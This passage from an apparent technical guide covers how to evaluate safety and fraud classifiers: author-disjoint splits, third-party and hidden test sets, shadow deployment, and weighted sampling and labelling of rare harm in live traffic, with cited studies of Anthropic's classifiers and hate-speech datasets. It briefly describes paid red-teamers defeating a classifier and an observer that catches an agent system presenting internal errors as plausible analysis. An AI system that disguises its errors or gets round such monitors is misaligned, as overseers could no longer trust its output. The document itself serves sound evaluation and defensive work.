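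After the run, the engineer should read the misses and fix them, but the set is development data from then on, as Yang's 630 scenarios became. The bank can prepare for this by holding back every scenario by some authors for a later test. Holding back some scenarios from every author would work less well, because the engineer would already have seen examples of each author's writing.

#### Results by author

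Suppose ten authors write 30 harmful scenarios each and the classifier's overall recall is 81%. That figure alone wouldn't reveal a recall of only 40% on one author's scenarios. If the true recall is 85%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 points on 30 scenarios, so a recall between 72% and 98% on any one author's scenarios would be unremarkable, but 40% is far below that range. That author may have thought of a kind of fraud that the others missed, or may have misread the policy. Reading the 18 scenarios the classifier missed should show which.

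### Author-disjoint splits

An external set tests a finished classifier, but a developer who has items from many authors can also test during development with an author-disjoint split, in which nobody who wrote training items also wrote test items. Paraphrases and other variants have to be on the same side of the split as the original. If language models wrote the items, the developer can treat each model as an author. The developer can roughly estimate how much sharing authors affects the result by comparing it with the result from a random split of the same size, as Geva and colleagues did.

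One example is the fixed set of red-team exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues used at Anthropic. None of those red-teamers' work had gone into training, so the classifiers could not score well by recognising a particular red-teamer's habits. The red-teaming programme paid bounties, which gave the red-teamers a reason to make the classifiers fail. Anthropic was responsible for the policy, the sample and the labels. Language models assigned the labels using a grading rubric.

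The split did not control for two things. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers that gave the best result on the test set itself, so the combined scores are slightly too good. The effect is probably small for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. The harmless exchanges also came from a different source, WildChat, where most people are not asking about dangerous science. At the thresholds set on WildChat, a probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier that needs more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The main result would have included that difference if the red-teamers had also written matched harmless requests.

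Author-disjoint splits can fail when different groups of people supply the harmful and harmless items. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) showed this with walking data in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*. They trained a model to recognise Parkinson's disease, with no person in both the training and test data, and it reached an AUC of 0.882. But one of the three sites had supplied only patients and another only healthy people, and a model given only the site reached an AUC of 0.955. At the one site with both groups, the walking data gave an AUC of 0.668, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.836, which includes chance (0.5).

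The bank would create the same problem if fraud investigators wrote all its harmful scenarios and call-centre staff wrote all the harmless ones. A classifier could learn to identify harmful scenarios by the investigators' jargon, and this would work even on scenarios from investigators whose writing it had never seen. Having every author write both kinds removes this shortcut.

### Tests by third parties

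Most published guardrail results still come from developers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other defences for agents that use external tools and concluded that no two results could be compared, because the data and scoring rules differed.

Artificial Analysis partly solves this. It ran many guardrails on the same 7,232 prompts and published the instructions it gave each one. The test is independent in who ran it, but not fully in interest, because Artificial Analysis's partner, NVIDIA, makes several of the guardrails. It is hardly independent at all in custody, because all three data sets are public and any developer could have trained on them. One of the sets, WildGuardTest, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes WildGuard, one of the guardrails in the comparison.

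A hidden test set would address custody because the evaluator would keep the items private, return only summary scores and limit how often a developer could submit. No public comparison of guardrails appears to use one. Hiding the items is easiest with guardrails that the evaluator can run on its own computers, as Artificial Analysis did with all but OpenAI's moderation service, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Testing a service like that means sending the items to its operator, so the set may stay hidden for only one run.

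Outsiders cannot check the labels in a secret test set. Yang and the developers in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* published their test sets, so anyone can find mistakes in them, but anyone can also train on the items. An evaluator could publish a random sample of a hidden set and replace those items before the next round.

### When the external set follows another policy

A developer whose classifier scores low on an external test may object that it was right under its own policy, and the sepsis case shows that this objection can be valid even against a serious test. Some guardrails accept a written policy along with each item, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by supplying the policy the labels were based on. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails this way and reports separate results for kinds of policy used in training and for definitions held out of it. This method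 works only if the policy matches the labels. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each type of guardrail that accepts a policy, and used it on all three data sets, although each came with its own labels.

For a classifier with a fixed policy, the evaluator can have people relabel a sample of the external set under the developer's policy, then report both scores. The sample should include items that the classifier got right. Suppose an external set has 400 harmful items, of which the classifier flags 280, and 600 harmless ones, of which it flags 30. Relabelling suggests that the developer's policy would change the following labels:

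- 5% of the harmful items that the classifier flagged
- 50% of the harmful items that it missed
- 40% of the harmless items that it flagged
- 2% of the harmless items that it let through

| | External policy | Developer's policy | Developer's policy, only errors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

Recall is 30 points short of 100%. Disagreement about policy accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 20 are classifier errors even under the developer's own standard. If the evaluator had relabelled only the apparent errors, every changed label would have favoured the classifier, and its false positive rate would have appeared to be just over half its actual value.

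The people who relabel should not work for the developer or see the classifier's verdicts. The policy has to predate the test, or the developer could read an exception into it for each miss. Even with these safeguards, relabelling cannot show whose policy is better. Under the bank engineer's policy, the classifier was right to let through the letter about the mother's savings. If a specialist in financial abuse called that a miss, the bank would need to know before deciding whether to change the policy.

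## How does shadow deployment work, and what can it measure?

Even a well-built external test set contains only the cases its authors thought to write. Shadow deployment uses messages from real users instead. The bank's new fraud classifier labels each customer message as it arrives, but its labels don't affect the chat assistant's replies.

Hospitals call the same method a silent trial. *The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent data sets. According to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, healthcare still has no formal guidance on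 running such trials.

### The procedure

Suppose the bank already has an older classifier that blocks messages, and its engineer wants to replace it. A shadow deployment would go as follows:

1. The engineer freezes the candidate, meaning the model, its threshold and any written policy, under one version number.
2. The bank's software copies each live message, or a random share of them, to the candidate. If the candidate judges replies, it also needs the assistant's reply.
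3. For each copy, the software logs the candidate's score, verdict, version and delay, along with the older classifier's verdict.
4. The older classifier alone decides what to block.
5. After a fixed period, the engineer compares the two sets of verdicts, and other people label some of the messages.
6. If the candidate meets criteria that the bank set in advance, it starts blocking messages for a small share of customers and later for everyone. The bank keeps the older version ready in case something goes wrong.

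*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence at Uber for a guardrail that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. Each policy under test is a fixed copy, so nobody can edit it during the test. The same copy runs in shadow on a sample of traffic and then goes into a limited release.

Logging the score as well as the verdict lets the engineer calculate how many messages the candidate would have flagged at another threshold. The log also needs a separate entry for messages that the candidate never judged. At Uber, 2.1% of production prompts exceed the guardrail's length limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the model. Counting such messages as harmless would overstate the classifier's coverage.

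Privacy limits what the log can hold. Uber's routine records contain identifiers and measurements instead of messages. The company keeps only a sample of the content, removes or minimises sensitive details and deletes the sample after a set period. The bank would also have to keep some messages so that people could label them.

Delay matters because customers have to wait for an enforcing classifier's verdict. Uber wants at least 90% of its guardrail's calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In a load test on one processor, the guardrail met that target at every traffic level tested, but the slowest 1% of calls took more than 100 milliseconds once traffic reached 30 requests a second. A shadow run measures such delays under real load without making customers wait. But Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for software engineers, warns that a test system may look faster than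 it is if it shares a cache with the live system, which has already loaded the data the test system needs.

### Replay, shadow deployment and canary release

A shadow run usually comes after offline replay and before a canary release. In offline replay, the engineer runs the candidate on stored conversations. In a canary release, the candidate acts on a small part of live traffic for a limited time.

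| | Offline replay | Shadow deployment | Canary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Stored conversations | Live requests | A small share of live requests |
| What a flag does | Nothing | Nothing | Blocks the request |
| What the test adds | Verdicts on real text | Flag rate, delay and cost under current conditions | People's responses to blocks |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers automated controllers for systems such as communication networks, recommends all three in that order, after ordinary offline tests. Replay takes few resources and the engineer can repeat it, but the stored conversations may be out of date. Of the three, only a canary release can measure the effects of blocking, but it exposes some customers to the candidate's mistakes. *AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction in medicine. A silent trial measures how a model behaves, while measuring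 its effect on patients requires a prospective trial in which doctors use it.

The bank should assign whole accounts to the canary release, rather than single messages. Google points out that a response from the new version can change what a user sends next, which the old version may then receive. If the new version blocks a customer's message, the customer might rephrase it and get it past the old version, which would muddle the results for both.

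### Comparing two classifiers on the same messages

Running both classifiers on the same messages makes the comparison fair. If the bank instead compared the candidate's flag rate this month with the older classifier's rate last month, a holiday or a new scam might explain the difference.

Suppose the candidate and the older classifier disagree on some messages during the shadow run, and people label every message that either one flagged.

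| Flagged by | Messages | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 120 | 50 |
| Only the older one | 60 | 5 |
| Only the candidate | 90 | 20 |

The older classifier caught 55 harmful messages and raised 125 false alarms, while the candidate caught 70 and raised 140. The candidate's recall is therefore 1.27 times as high, however many harmful messages both classifiers missed. Neither classifier's actual recall is known, because it depends on that number. The candidate's recall would be 70% if there were 100 harmful messages in all, but 7% if there were 1,000.

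The comparison is harder for a candidate classifier that scores replies. When the older classifier blocks a message, the assistant writes no reply, so the candidate has nothing to score.

A high rate of agreement between the candidate and the system in force can hide poor performance at blocking, so it does not replace labelling. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) reports a shadow test of a checker that predicted whether an agent's work was ready for acceptance. The checker agreed with the existing rules in 98.58% of 1,548 comparable cases, almost all of them cases where it correctly predicted that the work could proceed. In the full set of 2,044 cases, it gave 518 block verdicts, of which two were correct. The developers did not give it the power to block.

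The checker also caught both of the cases that needed blocking. The developers rightly did not treat this as an estimate of its recall, since a 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 2 runs from about 16% to 100%.

### A month of Claude traffic

Anthropic has published one of the few shadow results for a large chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A probe screens all traffic first, as in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard. It escalated about 5.5% of queries to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The full system flagged 0.05% of all queries.

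The 5.5% escalation rate largely determines the running cost. In the team's previous two-stage system, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The probe costs almost nothing, so only the second stage's 23% remains. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces that to about 13% of the previous system's cost, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The team could not have measured the escalation rate on red-team transcripts, because a good first stage escalates nearly all of them.

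#### The comparison with 0.38%

The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, and Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes an 87% drop. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It was already a large improvement on an earlier prototype they had built for red-teaming, which refused about 44% of traffic. But the 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things.

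| | 0.38% (2025) | 0.05% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Refusals added to the model's own | All flags |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Data | Random sample of 5,000 | A month of live traffic |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The effects of these differences do not all go in the same direction. A measure of added refusals excludes flagged requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the earlier system's flag rate was probably higher than 0.38%. The overlap between classifier flags and model refusals can be large on harmful prompts. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated guardrail blocks from model refusals in tests of 100 harmful prompts each. In one setting, a guardrail blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44.

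Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged queries raises the measured rate. If conversations averaged five queries and each flagged conversation contained one flagged query, flagging 0.38% of conversations would mean flagging 0.076% of queries.

The false positive rate also depends on which subjects the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. A comparison on the same subjects might therefore show an improvement larger than 87%. The 0.38% rate comes from 19 of 5,000 conversations, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.2% to 0.55%.

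Cunningham and colleagues' own table allows a closer comparison, with production refusal rates of 0.073% for their version of the previous generation and 0.050% for the final system, a drop of about a third. Two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages are low cost and resistance to attack.

This comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models. According to a caption in the paper, the production rates come from the first week after deployment, while the main text gives 0.05% for the month in shadow. Running all four systems in shadow on the same month's queries would have made their rates directly comparable.

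#### WildChat as a guide to production

The production figures also show how well the thresholds that Anthropic had set on WildChat carried over to live traffic.

| | Flag rate on WildChat | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 0.1% (second stage alone) | 0.036% |

Refusal rates on WildChat were of the right order of magnitude, but they were 1.4 to 2.8 times the production rates. For the two-stage system, part of the gap comes from the design, because the first stage can only remove flags that the second would have raised. The other two systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other. A developer with a strict limit on refusals would want a shadow run before relying on a threshold set with public data.

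### An observer with nothing to report

A shadow run can also produce no flags. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built an observer that checks what an AI agent system sends its user for internal errors the system has presented as plausible content, such as an error page turned into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Although the observer is not a safety classifier, it also has to find rare failures in ordinary output. It applies five fixed rules once a day and calls a language model only if a rule fires.

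A rule against repeated filler text wrongly flagged star ratings as filler on its first production run, in June 2026. About ten sources used such ratings legitimately, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer then ran in shadow for 26 days without raising an alarm.

Wu set the criteria for promotion before looking at the shadow data. The observer could have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and needed either a confirmed catch or a clean record. It passed with a clean record and began enforcing in late July. It raised no alarms in the 12 days of enforcement that Wu analysed, or in 56 further runs up to early October.

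The quiet period is useful evidence about false alarms. If days are independent, 26 without an alarm imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an alarm on any given day is below about 11%. The quiet period is not evidence about recall, because if no relevant errors occurred, even an observer that catches every error would have raised no alarms. Wu reports the observer's live precision as undefined because there were no alarms.

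The observer may have missed errors. In offline tests, the five rules caught all six known examples but none of four errors that Wu had not designed a rule for. A September audit also found that when a source ran more than once a day, the observer read only the last section from that day. The bug predated the shadow run, so some of those 26 quiet days included text the observer never read.

An operator can check for this kind of fault by sending a few items with known labels through the live pipeline. If the classifier misses an item that it caught offline, the pipeline is probably broken. Catching them all shows only that the pipeline works and that the classifier recognises those hand-written items.

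### The same flag rate with different errors

Anthropic's 0.05% is harder to interpret than it may seem. Here are three imaginary classifiers that each flag 500 queries in a million.

| Harmful queries | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 80% |

A shadow log gives the flag rate but not the prevalence, recall or false positive rate. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% flag rate a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper measured flags on all traffic, and some of those flags may have been correct.

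Labelling the 500 flagged queries would give the precision and the false positive rate. Estimating recall also requires labelling a sample of the traffic that the classifier did not flag. Pal and colleagues do a version of this at Uber, using a stronger language model to judge production exchanges without access to the guardrail's decision. Independent adjudicators then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree.

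The flag rate also has a margin of error. With $k$ independent flags, the 95% interval is roughly $\pm 2/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate, so 100 flags give a margin of about 20%. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a bank with 10,000 messages a day would need 20 days to collect that many. It would need longer if a few customers caused most of the flags, because those flags would not be independent.

### Nobody has been blocked yet

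In a shadow run, the assistant still answers flagged messages, and the conversation continues. A customer who asks for help with a forged invoice may then ask for a matching letterhead, a reminder email and a second invoice. The candidate classifier flags all four requests, but if it had been enforcing, it would have blocked the first, and the other three might never have come. The engineer can partly correct for these extra flags by counting only the first flag in each conversation.

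Blocking can also create more flags, because some legitimate customers rephrase a blocked message and each new attempt may trigger the classifier again. Others give up and phone the bank. The shadow log contains neither response, so it can't show how much trouble a false positive causes.

Shadow deployment also can't measure how attackers respond to a new classifier, because the classifier blocks nothing during the run and gives them no reason to try to get past it. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to defeat their final system, the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. *Regime-Conditional Verification* gives adapting adversaries and changing usage as reasons why a deployed classifier's verdicts get worse over time. The commercial guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* went into production on March 30, 2026. From April to June, its developers changed it in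 response to 15 kinds of threat, and each round of changes began with something that the version in use had let through on customers' traffic. Some of those threats may have existed before the launch, but a shadow run in March could not have included any that appeared later.

Shadow deployment also leaves the blocking mechanism untested. Sharma and colleagues found that a mistake in their red-teaming deployment let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response. A shadow log would have recorded those flags as successes. Wu discovered just before promotion that the switch from shadow to enforcement was not connected to anything. On the first day of enforcement, another bug kept the observer's verdicts from affecting the system's quality scores, although its reports indicated otherwise. Before a canary release, the bank should send test messages through the whole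 system and check that the customer's screen shows a block.

### Harm that the operator sees but does not stop

If the candidate correctly flags a fraud that the older classifier misses, the bank records the flag but lets the fraud happen. The shadow run did not cause the harm, since the older classifier would have missed the fraud anyway. But a victim might reasonably ask why the bank did not act on the flag.

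Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which the results of software that looks for signs of lung cancer were hidden from radiologists and reviewed only afterwards. This protected patients from the software's mistakes and left their usual care unchanged, but it also meant that nobody acted on a patient's result, even if the software was right. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent when a model may produce findings that doctors could use.

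The argument for waiting is strongest when nobody knows how many flags are correct. If precision turned out to be 2%, acting on every flag would mean investigating 49 innocent customers for each fraudster. The argument weakens as labels come in, and it is weakest for severe harms, where a quick human review is a small burden compared with the harm of a miss. The bank could have staff review the highest-scoring flags the same day, with a written rule for when to intervene, and end the shadow run early if enough of those flags prove correct.

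If staff suspend an account during shadow deployment, its later messages are missing from the traffic, so harm appears rarer than it would have without the suspension. The log should record each intervention and its date so that the engineer can account for the missing messages when estimating error rates.

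## How is live traffic turned into a labelled test set when harm is rare?

To estimate error rates from a shadow log, people have to label some of the exchanges, both flagged and unflagged. The operator can keep this labelled sample of real traffic, with known sampling probabilities, as a test set called a production evaluation corpus. The main obstacle is that nearly all traffic is harmless, so a labeller can read for days without finding the harmful exchanges needed to estimate recall.

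### The cost of a simple random sample

The simplest method is to label exchanges chosen at random, so that any rate in the sample estimates the same rate in the traffic. When harm is rare, this takes a lot of labelling. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 random tweets by users in Nigeria, and only 49 tweets (0.16%) were hateful. That is about 1,800 labels per hateful tweet, and 49 tweets are still too few to measure recall precisely. If a classifier caught about 60% of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from roughly 46% to 72%.

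The team also built another set by having ten classifiers each score 100 million tweets, then labelling 200 high-scoring tweets from each classifier. Half of these 2,000 tweets were hateful, so this set contained about 20 times as many hateful tweets as the other and took a fifteenth of the labelling. However, the results on the two sets were very different.

| Test set | Hateful share | Mean average precision |
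|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | Between a quarter and a third | 73.8% |
| High-scoring tweets | 50% | 81.9% |
| Random tweets | 0.16% | 20.9% |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the prevalence, which is 0.16% for the random tweets and 50% for the high-scoring tweets. The score of 21% on the random tweets is therefore far above chance, and much of the gap between it and the 82% on the high-scoring tweets comes from the effect of prevalence on precision. But 21% is the relevant figure for anyone who has to act on the flags.

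The high-scoring set also left out any hateful tweets that all ten classifiers missed, because a tweet could enter it only if at least one of them gave it a high score. Searching by keyword would have been worse, since about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the 134 keywords that the team had linked to hate or to frequently targeted groups. The classifiers ranked similarly on all three sets, so the high-scoring set was still useful for choosing one.

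*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Publicly available classifiers had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic data sets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for known difficulties. Low prevalence was only part of the reason, as classifiers also did better in languages and countries where the groups targeted in academic data resembled those targeted in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Even samples of 20,000 tweets yielded only 31 hateful ones for Kenya and 430 for India.

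The general-purpose language models in that test were small ones from 2024. A later audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added OpenAI's GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, and none of the other classifiers had both high recall and high precision at any threshold. GPT-5.1 is now several versions old, so current models may do better. The audit also found that classifiers rank tweets much better than they classify them. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so people can use a classifier's scores to decide where to look.

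### Sampling by score band

An operator can divide traffic into bands by score and label a larger share of the bands where harm is more likely. To undo the resulting imbalance, each labelled item gets a weight equal to one divided by its probability of entering the sample. An item that had a 1 in 110 chance of selection stands for 110 items. If $q_i$ is that probability for item $i$, $H$ is the set of labelled items that are harmful and $F$ is the set that the classifier flagged, then

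$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H \cap F} 1/q_i}{\sum_{i \in H} 1/q_i}.$$

Suppose the bank's shadow log has 1,000,000 exchanges, of which the candidate classifier flagged 500. The bank has people label all 500 flagged exchanges, 1,000 of the 9,500 that scored just below the threshold, and 9,000 of the other 990,000.

| Band | Exchanges | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in band |
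|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,500 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 40 | 380 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 9,000 | 110 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 330 |

Precision is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Estimated recall is 300 out of 680, or 44%, so the classifier probably misses more harm than it catches. Labelling only the flagged exchanges would have given the bank the precision but no evidence of the estimated 380 misses just below the threshold.

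The last band could still contain harmful exchanges, even though none appeared in the sample of 9,000 from its 990,000. If a share $h$ of the band is harmful, the chance of drawing $n$ harmless exchanges in a row is $(1-h)^n$, or approximately $e^{-nh}$, which falls to 5% when $nh$ is about 3. So when a sample of $n$ exchanges contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. Here the limit is 3 in 9,000, or 330 exchanges in the whole band. If all 330 exist, there are 1,010 harmful exchanges in total and recall is about 30%.

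The estimate for the middle band also has sampling error. With 40 harmful exchanges out of 1,000 sampled, the 95% interval for the number of harmful exchanges in the band is roughly 280 to 510, so recall would be between 37% and 52% even if the last band contained no harm.

Leaving out the weights would seriously distort the recall estimate. The classifier flagged 300 of the 340 harmful exchanges in the labelled sample, which gives an unweighted recall of 88%.

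A simple random sample with the same number of labels, 10,500, would be far less informative. It would contain about seven harmful exchanges, and the classifier would have flagged about three of them. The 95% interval for 3 out of 7 is about 16% to 75%.

#### Harm far below the threshold

Real data suggest that the lowest band usually contains some harmful examples. In NaijaHate, the best classifier's top 1% of scores contained 60% of the hateful tweets and its top 10% contained 76%, so about a quarter were in the bottom 90%. Ignoring a middle band is also risky. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimated how many add-ons for AI agents have security flaws, but left out those for which its classifier's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6. When reviewers checked 50 of these, 22 had real flaws, and experts disagreed about another nine.

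The large weight in the lowest band also makes the estimate sensitive to a single label. If one of the 9,000 labelled exchanges had been harmful, it would have counted as 110, and estimated recall would have dropped from 44% to 38%. The bank should have a second person check any exchange labelled harmful in this band before accepting the result. Labelling another 9,000 exchanges from the band and again finding no harmful ones would halve the upper limit to 165 and raise the worst case for recall from 30% to about 36%.

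#### How strongly to favour high scores

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested sampling by score band in a simulation. The classifier picked out paragraphs about wages from notes of meetings with companies, and its true recall was 95%. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands and weighting the results gave the correct recall on average, as random sampling did, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

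Pinterest uses a version without fixed bands, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as large as when selecting by views alone. The system adds a small constant to every score because an item with a score of zero could otherwise never enter the sample, and no weighting could correct for its absence.

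Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the risk score to different powers. Going from a power of 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because the few low-scoring items in the sample had very large weights. Making the score much worse at separating violations from other content did less damage, widening the interval by 63% while the estimates stayed correct on average. The bank can therefore use scores from the classifier it is testing to choose the sample, as long as people provide the labels.

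Sampling can also be unequal within each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used this combination in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* to estimate classifiers' overall error rates. For an image classifier with an error rate of 1%, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, unequal sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, but adding bands made it more accurate than random sampling. On another data set, however, unequal sampling was clearly more efficient without bands.

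### Labelling the sample

The bank should show reviewers the earlier messages and the assistant's instructions. "Do the same for the other account" could be fraud or routine administration, depending on what came before. In HateDay, many of the apparently harmless tweets that classifiers scored highest were replies, and Tonneau and colleagues note that some may have been hateful but were impossible to judge without context.

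It is harder to decide whether reviewers should see later messages, because a customer's purpose may become clear only three messages after the exchange in question. The bank could ask reviewers for one label before they see the later messages and another afterwards. If only the second label is "harmful", the classifier missed something that nobody could have recognised at the time.

Reviewers should not see the classifier's score or verdict. A reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged an exchange may be more likely to call it harmful, which would raise measured precision. One who knows that it passed may read less carefully and miss harm, which would raise measured recall. For a check of matched faces, *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) mixed pairs from all score bands in random order and hid both the score and the band. Under the instructions in *From Triage to Impact* (2026),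 a benchmark for Persian hate speech, labellers also cannot see each other's answers or a language model's labels.

Keeping labellers attentive is another problem when about 97% of the exchanges they read are harmless. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues hid four known positives in each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back for relabelling if a labeller missed one. The bank could do the same, but would have to leave the planted items out of its estimates.

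#### Disagreement

Labellers disagree most about the items that might be harmful. In the audit, raw agreement on whether a tweet was a scam exceeded 97%, but the average kappa across languages was 0.25. Of 80,000 tweets, 955 were labelled as scams by at least one of the three labellers, 148 by at least two and 34 by all three.

A fraud classifier's recall could be very different on cases with unanimous labels and cases decided by majority. In HateDay, classifiers missed hateful tweets more often when the labellers had disagreed about them, so a test set that kept only unanimous cases would overstate recall. The bank should report recall separately for majority and unanimous labels. It should also check agreement in each language it serves. In the African hate speech data that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) used, all labellers agreed on 76% of the Yoruba texts but only 36% of the Somali ones.

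The audit's first author also reviewed every tweet that at least one labeller had called hateful. This takes little work because there are few such tweets, but any hateful tweet that all three labellers overlooked stayed in the harmless group.

The written policy also affects the measured prevalence. HateDay put the average prevalence of hate at 0.7%, while the audit put it at 0.29% for tweets from the same day. The averages cover slightly different samples, but the audit's narrower definition probably explains much of the difference. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of hate in German, whereas the audit followed Twitter's policy, which did not cover them.

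### Correcting a model judge

A language model can label far more exchanges than people can. Pinterest's model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But a model judge makes errors, and when harm is rare its false positives can outnumber the real cases. The operator can estimate those errors by having people label a random subset of the same items. If the judge has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and $h$ is the true harmful share, the share that the judge calls harmful is

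$$p = rh + f(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a judge labels all 9,500 exchanges in the bank's middle band and marks 433 of them (4.56%) as harmful. On the human-labelled subset, the judge's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. The corrected share is $(0.0456-0.01)/(0.90-0.01)$, or 4.0%, which gives 380 harmful exchanges instead of 433.

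The same judge would be nearly useless in the lowest band. Even if all 990,000 exchanges there were harmless, it would call about 9,900 of them harmful. The bank could subtract these only if it knew the false positive rate very precisely. If people labelled 9,000 exchanges and found that the judge was wrong about 90, the estimated rate would be 1% with a margin of about ±0.2 points, or ±2,000 exchanges across the band. From the human labels alone, the bank could already limit the number of harmful exchanges in the band to about 330. The judge can still help people find candidates. The bank could put the exchanges the judge flags in a separate band and have people label a larger share of them, so that the estimate still depends on human labels.

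The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, since dividing by a small $r-f$ magnifies every error in the other figures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares it with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled share $\bar{y}$ and adjusts it:

$$\hat{h} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}).$$

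Here $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all items that the judge flags as harmful, $\hat{p}_{\text{human}}$ is the share that the judge flags among the items people labelled, and $\lambda$ is a number chosen to reduce the variance. When the judge is poor, $\lambda$ can be close to zero, so the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals from this method stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage even with a poor judge.

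Both methods can give wrong estimates if the human-labelled items differ in kind from the items being estimated. Fiedler had one model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's value of $r-f$ was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, and using the errors measured on one model's answers to correct both sets can reverse the comparison between the models. For the bank, this means estimating the judge's errors separately in each score band, because harmful exchanges with low scores are probably harder for the judge as well. For a similar reason, Dobi and colleagues draw the items for human checking from the same probability sample as the items the model labels.

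Errors can also differ by subject. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that four language models applied different standards to hate speech depending on the group it targeted, although each had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck. The judge also should not come from the classifier's maker. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's moderation service did especially well on one test set partly because an OpenAI model supplied the labels.

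### Splitting by user and date

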